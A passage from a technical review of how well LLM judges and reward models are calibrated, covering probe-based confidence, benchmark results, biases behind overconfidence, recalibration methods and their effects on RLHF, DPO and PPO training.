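Radharapu and colleagues trained their probes on two datasets from the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). In PPE Correctness, one answer in each pair is objectively right. In PPE Preference, the label is a person's choice between two replies. They tested the probes on other PPE pairs and on two benchmarks not used in training, JudgeBench and RewardBench. RewardBench is an easier collection of chat, safety, coding and reasoning pairs. The judges marked J1 are versions their developers fine-tuned for judging. Each cell shows the ECE in percent, first for stated confidence and then for the probe.

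| Judge | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 17.4 → 7.5 | 16.6 → 9.3 | 18.8 → 11.9 | 3.8 → 14.5 |
| Llama 70B | 13.1 → 2.5 | 12.1 → 4.7 | 14.5 → 7.7 | 4.5 → 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 10.8 → 2.8 | 19.4 → 7.7 | 10.7 → 5.9 | 2.7 → 10.6 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 21.3 → 6.9 | 18.8 → 6.6 | 26.3 → 13.5 | 0.7 → 19.0 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 7.4 → 1.8 | 12.0 → 3.9 | 15.5 → 7.4 | 7.8 → 14.0 |
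| J1 Qwen 32B | 10.5 → 3.9 | 19.5 → 7.2 | 11.3 → 4.8 | 4.3 → 12.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16.0 → 6.8 | 8.9 → 5.8 | 13.1 → 7.7 | 6.7 → 8.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.2 → 11.9 | 22.3 → 17.1 | 12.7 → 12.6 | 1.9 → 19.2 |

The probes cut the expected calibration error (ECE) for every judge on the PPE datasets, often by more than half. They also helped on JudgeBench, except with GPT-OSS-20B, but on RewardBench they were worse than stated confidence for all eight judges.

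Stated confidence matches accuracy on RewardBench mainly because the benchmark is easy enough to justify high confidence. J1 Llama 8B was right 84 percent of the time there and had an ECE of 0.7 percent, the lowest in the table. On JudgeBench it was right only 55 percent of the time and its ECE was 26 percent. If that error was all overconfidence, its average confidence fell only from about 84 percent on RewardBench to about 81 percent on JudgeBench.

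Confidence can't exceed 100 percent, so if a judge is right 94 percent of the time, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 6 points. A low expected calibration error on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the judge's confidence will match its accuracy on harder cases.

The probes seem to have a similar weakness, but toward underconfidence. J1 Llama 8B was right about 60 percent of the time on the kind of data used to train its probe. On RewardBench it was right 84 percent of the time, and the probe's ECE of 19 percent is consistent with an average confidence of about 65 percent. The probe's confidence apparently still reflected much of the difficulty of its training data. Radharapu and colleagues describe this as caution and argue that it is desirable in medicine, law or finance, where wrongly trusting a verdict can do serious harm. Verdicts with high probe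 confidence were indeed more accurate than those with high stated confidence, but there were fewer of them. A team that sends low-confidence verdicts to a person would therefore review more of them than necessary.

The training loss affects which benchmark has the larger calibration error. In a separate comparison on Qwen 32B, a probe trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 8.4 percent on JudgeBench and 14.8 percent on RewardBench. With log loss, the figures were almost reversed, at 15.3 and 8.0 percent. Both losses are proper scoring rules and would lead to the same probabilities with unlimited data, so the difference must come from how the probe fits a limited set of examples.

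Part of the probes' advantage may be ordinary recalibration, since they were trained on 4,000 labels and the other methods used none. The probes mostly corrected the general level of confidence and were only slightly better than stated confidence at picking out wrong verdicts. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 and was within 2.5 points of stated confidence's AUROC for six of the seven judges tested. Comparing the probes with stated confidence recalibrated on the same 4,000 labels would show how much the hidden states contribute.

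### Newer models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has results for models released up to early 2026, though it measures their confidence in their own answers. The researchers wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions and ran 15 models on them three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. For each question, the model gave an answer and the probability that the answer was correct. For comparison, the last column below shows the Brier score a model would have had by reporting its own average accuracy every time.

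| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 6.7% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
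| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models had much better Brier scores than a constant confidence would have given, so their confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though newer, did much worse. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models.

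A model that is well calibrated on its own answers may not be well calibrated as a judge. Two of the models here also appear in Tian and colleagues' test on JudgeBench. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE for stated confidence was similar in both, at 17 percent here and 18 percent on JudgeBench, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 30 percent on JudgeBench, compared with 19 percent here. In Lail's experiment with human votes, the confidence of the newer GPT-5.6-terra did not track its errors.

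*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) measured judges' errors but not their confidence. Four models from three providers judged software patches written by AI agents, with test results as ground truth. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches when the agent was more capable. In a follow-up with eight agent configurations, the average rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. A confidence level that is correct for one agent's patches may therefore be wrong for its successor's, even if the judge stays the same.

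### Proposed causes of overconfidence

A judge without a reference answer must work out the right answer itself. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers without a reference. Adding the reference changed up to 85 percent of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human annotations.

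*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) showed that judges make most of their errors on questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and experts marked 1,200 model answers to these and to a set of math and reasoning questions. The researchers measured agreement between judges and experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer, making it use its own answer as the reference lowered its kappa from 0.86 to 0.16. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with expert-written references than GPT-4o did without them.

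Errors like these are hard to detect from a judge's confidence. If the judge and the model under test make the same mistake, the judge will mark the answer correct, and may do so every time it is sampled. Krumdick and colleagues took the majority of five samples for each verdict, and the problem remained. Neither study measured confidence. They explain why judges are wrong, but this explains overconfidence only if the judges' confidence doesn't drop on questions they can't answer.

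When a judge tends to accept answers, its calibration also depends heavily on how many of the answers are correct. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the research group AICET at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most accepted nearly all of the correct feedback but rejected little of the incorrect feedback. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. Its acceptances are right 86 percent of the time if 80 percent of the answers are correct, but only 40 percent of the time if 30 percent are correct. A judge that reports 86 percent confidence in every acceptance is calibrated in the first case and 46 points overconfident in the second.

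Reference answers improve a judge's accuracy on some tasks but not others. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 0.919 with a reference and 0.645 without a reference or background knowledge. Part of that gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. For summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a reference led the judge to flag correct sentences as errors, and a reference alone was no better than none. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) documents that judges may also disregard a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training.

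*Position bias*, the tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first or second, can directly cause overconfidence. A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time but agrees with itself in every run, so repeating the same prompt can't reveal the bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on each of 80 prompts, in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave ten identical verdicts on 92.5 percent of prompts in each order, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 82 percent in one order and 76 percent in the other. This consistency within each order doesn't show whether a judge picks the same winner when the order is swapped.

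Swapping the answers and averaging the two probabilities is a better check. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, the average is 0.55, which better reflects how well the judge can tell the answers apart. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) extends the idea by combining the two orders with three sets of instructions, for six runs per judge. In Tian and colleagues' results, position bias could explain much of the weakest judges' apparent overconfidence. It could explain less of the strongest judges' overconfidence, because swapping the answers can have changed their verdicts on at most about a quarter of the pairs.

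The case that length bias makes judges overconfident is less direct. Krumdick and colleagues list length among the features that earlier studies found to sway judges. But a judge that prefers longer answers is overconfident only if it stays confident on the pairs where length decides the verdict, and testing accuracy alone can't show whether it does.

Preference for a model's own writing can't be the main cause of overconfidence on JudgeBench, since GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair and judges from other companies were overconfident too. But a judge may still be more confident in its verdict because it wrote the verdict itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) compared how confident six open models were in their own answers and in the same answers when attributed to a user. Confidence was up to 26 percent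 higher for their own. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence reduced the overconfidence without retraining. A developer could try the same with a judge by putting its verdict into a new conversation as someone else's opinion and asking how likely it is to be right.

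## Do reward-model scores predict how often people agree?

A reward model's scores imply a probability for every pair of replies, so developers don't have to ask for its confidence or infer it from repeated runs, as they do with a judge. Developers mostly use reward models in the stage of training that Lambert (2026) calls preference fine-tuning in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This stage shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The ground truth for these qualities is usually what people choose, so the implied probability should match how often people choose the higher-scoring reply.

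### From scores to probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952, and its best-known use is ranking competitors, such as sports teams, from the results of their matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out what it assumes when the competitors are replies and the matches are human choices. Each reply has a fixed true value r. Each annotator adds a personal bias b to that value and picks the reply with the higher total. An annotator therefore prefers A to B when

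r_A + b_A > r_B + b_B, which is the same as b_B − b_A < r_A − r_B.

If the difference in biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the chance of this is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B).

The logistic distribution is a convenient assumption rather than a finding about people. With a standard normal distribution, a score gap of 2 would mean 98 percent agreement instead of 88 percent.

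Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and training usually compares replies to the same prompt, so the zero point can vary between prompts. A poem that scores 7 is not necessarily better than a proof that scores 4. Sun and colleagues argue for also comparing replies to different prompts, which would help put all the scores on one scale.

Suppose a reward model scores reply A 2 points above reply B. Since sigmoid(2) = 0.88, it predicts that 88 percent of people will prefer A. If people choose the higher-scoring reply in only 75 percent of such pairs, the gap should have been ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1. The gaps are too wide by a factor of about 1.8 (2/1.1), and dividing them all by 1.8 is temperature scaling with T = 1.8.

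| Score gap | Predicted agreement | After dividing the gap by 1.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 63% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |

The correction works only if the gaps are too wide by the same factor everywhere, so a developer should check it at several gap sizes.

To measure this, a tester should take the probability that the reward model gives to the higher-scoring reply in each pair and count how often people chose that reply. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that the expected calibration error (ECE) is meaningless if the tester uses the probability of the reply marked as the winner in the dataset, because every outcome then counts as "right".

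*InfAlign* (2024) uses "calibrated" in a different sense, which doesn't involve human agreement. It calls a reward model calibrated if a reply's score equals its rank among the policy's replies to the same prompt, so that a reply scoring 0.9 beats 90 percent of them. A reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data wasn't calibrated in this sense on most of ten prompts.

### Why training can make the gaps too wide

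Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which shows which response won but not how close the choice was. The training loss for a pair is −ln sigmoid(g), where g is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, and keeps falling as the gap widens. If the model can rank every training pair correctly, the data are *separable*. Once it does, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite gap minimizes it.

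Conflicting labels would stop this growth. If 100 people label the same pair and 75 choose A, the average loss is

0.75 × ln(1 + e^−g) + 0.25 × ln(1 + e^g).

The loss is smallest at g = ln 3 = 1.1, which corresponds to 75 percent. Widening the gap to 4 would raise the loss from 0.56 to 1.02. But as Sun and colleagues note, each reply in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. A large network can fit every label, including those that most people would disagree with. If it then produces equally wide gaps on new pairs, where it is right less often, it will be overconfident.

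In an experiment in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reward models built on Llama2-7B-chat had a lower ECE on RewardBench when their training labels contained more noise, which fits this explanation. If 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, the best score gap for even the most obvious pair is ln 9, or about 2.2, so noise limits how confident the model should become. Adding errors on purpose would be a poor remedy, because it also obscures what people prefer.

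Collecting several ratings per pair is a better remedy. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to state the share of annotators who prefer a reply. With only one label per pair, it rewards the stated probability using a Brier or logarithmic score, both of which are proper scoring rules. A model that sees the same pair many times could still memorise its label, however.

### Early results on human choices

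*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found little sign of overconfidence in reward models trained at Anthropic, which had 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers compared how often the crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring reply with the rate predicted by sigmoid(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. A model trained and tested on helpfulness data was very well calibrated. One trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with it somewhat more often than its gaps implied.

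Bai and colleagues typically trained the model on only one pass through the data, which gave it little opportunity to memorise labels. This may explain why the gaps were not too wide.

The test pairs resembled the training pairs, and the reward models were less reliable on other data. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they reached 86 percent accuracy but were confidently wrong on three items. In each, they scored a well-written but misleading reply above a better one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, they scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections far higher than a reply that said "I don't know". Anthropic researchers had written the misleading account, while the training data contained only replies from models.

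Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when both replies scored highly. They give three reasons:

- Telling two good replies apart may take more ability.
- The training data contained few very good replies.
- Two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores.

The last reason does not involve miscalibration. If the gap between two scores is 0.2, people should agree with a calibrated model only 55 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues describe their models as less calibrated at higher scores, but the drop in accuracy alone doesn't establish this. Showing it would require comparing pairs with the same gap at low and high scores.

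They concluded that further training would bring diminishing returns. Once most of a policy's replies score highly, the reward model is less able to identify the better ones, so the policy learns less from its scores. Partly for this reason, they collected new comparisons of the improved policy's replies and retrained the reward model about once a week.

### Newer reward models on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues tested a newer group of reward models, the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2. Each prompt in this 2025 benchmark has four replies, one of them correct. The researchers left out the "Ties" category, where several replies can be correct. They converted the scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

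P(reply i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

For example, scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 76, 10, 10 and 4 percent. Thies and colleagues pooled the probabilities of all the replies, sorted them into ten bins and compared each bin's average probability with the share of its replies that were correct.

Models with a low ECE also tended to be accurate, though the two rankings did not match perfectly. Part of the link may be arithmetic. A model with very wide score gaps always gives one reply a probability near 1 and the other three probabilities near 0. If it is right 80 percent of the time, the probabilities for its top replies, which make up a quarter of the pool, are about 20 points too high. The other three quarters have probabilities near 0 but are correct 6.7 percent of the time. The ECE is ¼ × 0.2 + ¾ × 0.067 = 0.10, half the error rate. Ranking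 very overconfident models by ECE is therefore the same as ranking them by accuracy. A model that scores all four replies equally, however, has an ECE of zero, because it gives each a probability of ¼ and exactly a quarter of the replies are correct.

The link with accuracy was strongest for safety and for a category that tests whether models notice off-topic replies. It was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise, checkable constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance come in degrees, so scores can change gradually with them. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because one mistake can make an answer wrong even when most of the text is good. They did not test this explanation.

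RewardBench 2 checks reward-model scores against a correct reply, not against the share of people who prefer that reply. Its results therefore measure how well the scores predict correctness, and are only indirect evidence of how well they predict agreement.

Thies and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated on pairs without being calibrated on which option people rank first. Suppose half of all people rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, so a reward model that gives all three the same score predicts every split correctly. The Plackett–Luce formula then gives each reply a one-in-three chance of being the favorite, even though nobody ranks B first. Calibration on pairs therefore doesn't guarantee calibration in best-of-N selection, which chooses among many replies at once.

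### Recalibrating the gaps

The most direct correction leaves the reward model alone and fits a map from its predicted probabilities to observed choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, needed realistic preference probabilities for a study of annotators, and suspected that open reward models were overconfident. They used histogram binning, which works as follows:

1. Sort half of the dataset's pairs by the predicted probability that the first reply wins.
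2. Divide them into 30 bins of equal size.
3. Replace every prediction in a bin with the share of its pairs in which the first reply won.

They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter model on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and to Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on Skywork's own preference data. In both cases, the recalibrated probabilities matched the labels in the other half of the data better than the original ones did. Most of the recalibrated probabilities for PKU-SafeRLHF were close to 50 percent, while most Skywork pairs had one clearly favored response.

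Binning can correct any pattern of error, but it needs many labels. With about 80,000 pairs in each dataset, each bin held roughly 1,300, enough to estimate its rate of agreement to within 2 or 3 percentage points. Each reward model's developers had also released the dataset used to correct its scores, so the model had probably been trained on many of the same pairs. If so, the corrected probabilities may still be too high for replies that weren't in the training data.

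Platt scaling needs far fewer labels because it fits only two numbers, a and b, in sigmoid(a × gap + b). *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8 percent with this method on the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of reply pairs with subtle differences. The paper fitted the two numbers on half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. Because both halves came from the same benchmark, the result doesn't show how well the fitted function would work on other prompts.

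### Correcting for over-valued models

These maps treat all pairs with the same prediction alike, so they cannot remove a bias toward one source of replies. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a bias in five open reward models. It compares the average scores they gave to various language models' replies with those language models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the replies of two anonymous models. The scores mostly rose with the ratings, but some models scored far higher than their ratings justified. One was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained further on preference data, which sometimes scored above much stronger models.

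Chatbot Arena publishes Elo ratings, which imply how often users prefer one model to another. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with 174 Elo points equal to a score gap of 1. CHARM adds a constant Δ to all of the over-valued model's scores so that the model's average predicted win rate against a reference model matches the Elo win rate. For example, if a reward model predicts an 80 percent win rate on every prompt and users' votes imply 40 percent, then Δ = ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.8/0.2) = −1.8.

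Unlike temperature scaling, this shift can change which reply scores higher. Zhu and colleagues used the shifted scores to relabel pairs of replies to 20,000 prompts, then trained the reward model further on the new labels. With GPT-4o-mini as the reference, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on RM-Bench rose from 69.9 to 71.5 percent overall, and from 68.7 to 73.9 percent on chat questions. Training on the same replies without the shift raised overall accuracy only to 70.0 percent, so the shift accounts for most of the gain. Three of the other reward models gained 0.5 to 1.1 points, and the one with the least initial bias lost 0.3. For two language models not used in the correction, predicted win rates also moved closer to users' votes.

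The shift lowers the scores of all of a model's replies, good or bad, so the reward model may partly learn to penalize that model's style. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning replies as in losing ones before the correction, but only 0.6 times as often afterwards. CHARM also corrects average win rates between models, not the probability for each pair of replies. And because the new labels still mark one reply in each pair as the winner, further training can still make the score gaps too wide.

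### Predicting a range of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, taken from the model's probabilities for the nine digits. The chance that people prefer A is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ p_A(s) × P(B's rating is below s), summed over all ratings s.

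A distribution of scores for each reply can represent cases that a single score cannot. Suppose reply A is equally likely to get a 5 or a 9, and reply B is certain to get a 6. A has the higher average rating, 7 against 6, but the predicted chance that A is preferred is only 50 percent. Under Bradley–Terry, the higher-scoring reply always has more than a 50 percent chance of being preferred.

An optional second step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to push the probabilities toward ratings of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3. The results for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench were:

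| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal training | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal training with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The ECE here measures whether the model puts replies in the right quality level, not whether it predicts choices between two replies. This favoured the version trained on quality labels, because it was trained on almost the same task. The comparison also doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model, so it can't show that ordinal ratings are better calibrated than ordinary scores. In a separate test, switching the same 32-billion-parameter model to the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percent.

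Limiting ratings to 1 through 9 does not limit confidence. When each training pair has one winner, the loss is lowest if every likely rating for the winner is above every likely rating for the loser, which makes the predicted preference 100 percent. The paper's analysis shows that training pushes winners' ratings toward 9 and losers' toward 1, and the paper presents this as an advantage because it separates good replies from bad ones. But when people disagree about a pair, this training makes the model overconfident unless the data include several people's choices.

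## What does a miscalibrated evaluator do to preference training?

An overconfident reward model can rank replies correctly and still score them too far apart. The harm this does depends on the training method, because some methods use the size of the gaps and others use only the order of the scores.

### When the scale of the rewards matters

Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. The policy then maximises

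average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the reply's reward. Rewards enter only as r/β, so doubling every gap leads to the same policy as halving β. For example, take two replies that are equally likely under the reference model. If their score gap is 1 and β is 0.5, the odds become e² to 1, and the policy writes the better reply 88 percent of the time and the other 12 percent. If the reward model doubles the gap to 2, the split is 98 to 2.

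At β = 1, the policy's odds of writing one reply rather than another equal the odds that people prefer it, as implied by the Bradley–Terry model. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair of replies, a calibrated reward model would lead the policy to write the favored reply 60 percent of the time. A reward model that implies 95 percent agreement would raise that to 95 percent.

If all the gaps are too wide by the same factor, a developer who tries several values of β will probably settle on a larger one and unknowingly cancel the error. Uneven errors are harder to cancel because no single β suits every kind of prompt. If the gaps are twice as wide as they should be on coding prompts but correct on requests for advice, the policy trains on code as if β were half as large.

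Real training also stops short of this optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against a reward model that they had altered to give higher rewards for headers, bold text and lists. Cutting β from 0.01 to 0.0025 should have quadrupled the eventual increase in formatting, but the increase was only 1.9 times as large. The rate of increase over the first 30 steps did not depend on β. Early in training, a feature such as formatting grows in proportion to its covariance with the reward across replies to the same prompt. Reward gaps that are too wide can therefore make the policy change faster from the first step, whereas a low β only has an effect later.

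Best-of-N is unaffected by the scale of the rewards. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, is partly affected. It draws a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every reward therefore has no effect, but a nonlinear distortion changes the result. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the reward model exaggerates the top score and gives 0, 1 and 4, they become −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so training makes the middle reply less likely when it should leave it unchanged.

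The division also discards the size of the gap between rewards, which would show how strongly people prefer one reply if the reward model were calibrated. In a group of two, the replies always get advantages of 1 and −1, whether people split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

### Training on labels written by a model

A miscalibrated evaluator can also do damage one step earlier, when it labels the pairs that a reward model learns from. In an early use of model-generated labels at Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022, *Constitutional AI*) showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, and asked which reply was less harmful. They normalised the model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" and used them as labels for 182,831 comparisons. They trained a reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then trained the policy against it.

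A label of this kind sets a target for the score gap. If the label says that reply A wins with probability q, the training loss is smallest at a gap of ln(q/(1 − q)):

| Label for reply A | Target gap | Policy's share for A at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99.99% |

The last column assumes that the two replies were equally likely before training. A reward model trained on an overconfident judge's labels learns reward gaps that are too wide, even if it fits those labels perfectly.

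Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that when the labelling model answered directly, its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and using them as labels gave much better results than rounding them to 0 or 1. Having the model reason in writing first made the labels more accurate but pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, as with other judges that reason before their verdict. Policies trained on those labels learned to write more extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 20 and 80 percent helped slightly, and 40 to 60 percent helped more, so the researchers used the narrower range for their main results. They judged the improvement by the quality and variety of the replies and gave no figures.

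The 40–60 limit reduces a label of 0.99 to 0.6, which shrinks the target gap by a factor of 11 but doesn't calibrate the labels. Because nearly all the raw probabilities were close to 0 or 1, nearly all the clamped ones were exactly 0.4 or 0.6, and an obvious case got the same label as a borderline one. If the judge was right on 85 percent of pairs, labels of 0.6 were heavily underconfident. The benefit may have come from smaller rewards for harmlessness, which would act like a larger β on those prompts. Repeated sampling would preserve the difference between clear and doubtful pairs.

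### Soft and noisy labels in direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. It treats

β × ln(policy probability / reference probability)

as the reply's reward and applies the usual pairwise loss. As with a reward model, labels of 0 or 1 keep widening the gap, but here the gap belongs to the policy itself, which can keep drifting from the reference for as long as training lasts. A soft label stops the drift at a definite point. At β = 0.1, a label of 0.6 tells the policy to multiply the odds of the favored reply by e^4.05, or about 58. A label of 0.99 tells it to multiply them by about 10²⁰.

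*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) adds such soft labels to a version of DPO and tests it on a standard benchmark and on data from a maternal health programme. The labels can come from a reward model's score gaps or from any of the usual measures of a judge's confidence. Those measures can disagree widely, as they do on JudgeBench, so the choice of measure partly determines how far training moves the policy.

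A different line of work keeps the hard labels and assumes that some of them are wrong. If a known fraction ε of labels are flipped, *robust DPO* uses the loss

[(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε),

which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as subtracting out the contribution of the flipped labels. On average over the flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. The denominator reaches zero at ε = 0.5, where the labels carry no information. The book puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent.

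Soft labels and robust DPO can set different targets from the same data. Suppose 75 percent of people prefer reply A and 10 percent of recorded labels are accidentally flipped, so that A wins 70 percent of the recorded comparisons. A soft label of 0.70 gives a target gap of 0.85, while robust DPO with ε, the assumed flip rate, set to 0.10 recovers the true gap of ln 3, or 1.10. But if the developer mistakes real disagreement for accidental flips and raises ε to 0.25, the corrected preference for A becomes 90 percent and the target gap rises to 2.2, producing the overconfidence that soft labels are meant to prevent.

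Some preference pairs are more likely than others to have flipped labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each pair from features such as reply length, since long replies may tire annotators and cause more mistakes. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each label as correct, reversed or a tie, and infers which from how strongly the policy favors one reply over the other. It starts with ordinary DPO and introduces the corrections gradually, because an untrained policy's preferences are weak evidence of whether a label is correct. But if the policy shares the judge's bias toward long or confident replies, the method will treat the resulting mistakes as correct labels.

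Random flips are also an easier test than a judge's real errors, which tend to favor the same kind of reply. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests both random and systematic errors. It flips 20 percent of the labels at random when training Mistral-7B, and for a smaller model it flips labels according to length, so that they favor short replies. Its method gives less weight to pairs with large, fragile gaps, which contained more of the wrong labels in its tests. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that DPO and three related methods differed substantially in how well they handled noisy labels. It also found that small models labelling their own replies did no better than chance on subjective datasets, a problem that no choice of loss can fix.

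### Rewards for sounding confident

A reward model can also be biased toward replies that sound confident. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the replies in RewardBench, using random whole numbers from 7 to 10 for high scores and 0 to 3 for low ones. When two copies of the same reply had different scores, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than before. The researchers examined ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-DPO-7B most closely.

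They then trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tried two fixes:

- *PPO-M* changes the reward model. Further training teaches it to score a preferred reply higher when its stated confidence is high, and a rejected reply higher when its stated confidence is low.
- *PPO-C* leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the reply as r, and then gives the policy r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5), where m is a running average of past rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

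Neither fix needs labels showing whether an answer is correct. The table gives the ECE, in percent, of Llama3-8B's stated confidence when it answered without reasoning first. In the third column, some training prompts asked for a confidence score, but the reward model was uncorrected.

| Dataset | Before PPO | PPO | PPO, confidence requested | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
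| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Leng and colleagues' results for this model give mixed support to their conclusion that PPO makes calibration worse. Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on four of the six datasets. But when the policy stated its confidence during training, so that the reward model could reward high confidence directly, the ECE rose on five of the six. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the reward model's bias passes to the policy.

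Both fixes gave a lower ECE than either version of ordinary PPO on every dataset in the table, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, stayed within 0.13 points of PPO's 8.00. But the fixes mostly lowered the general level of confidence. The AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.61, and on GSM8K the model was right about 11 percent of the time while its stated confidence was still nearly 100 percent.

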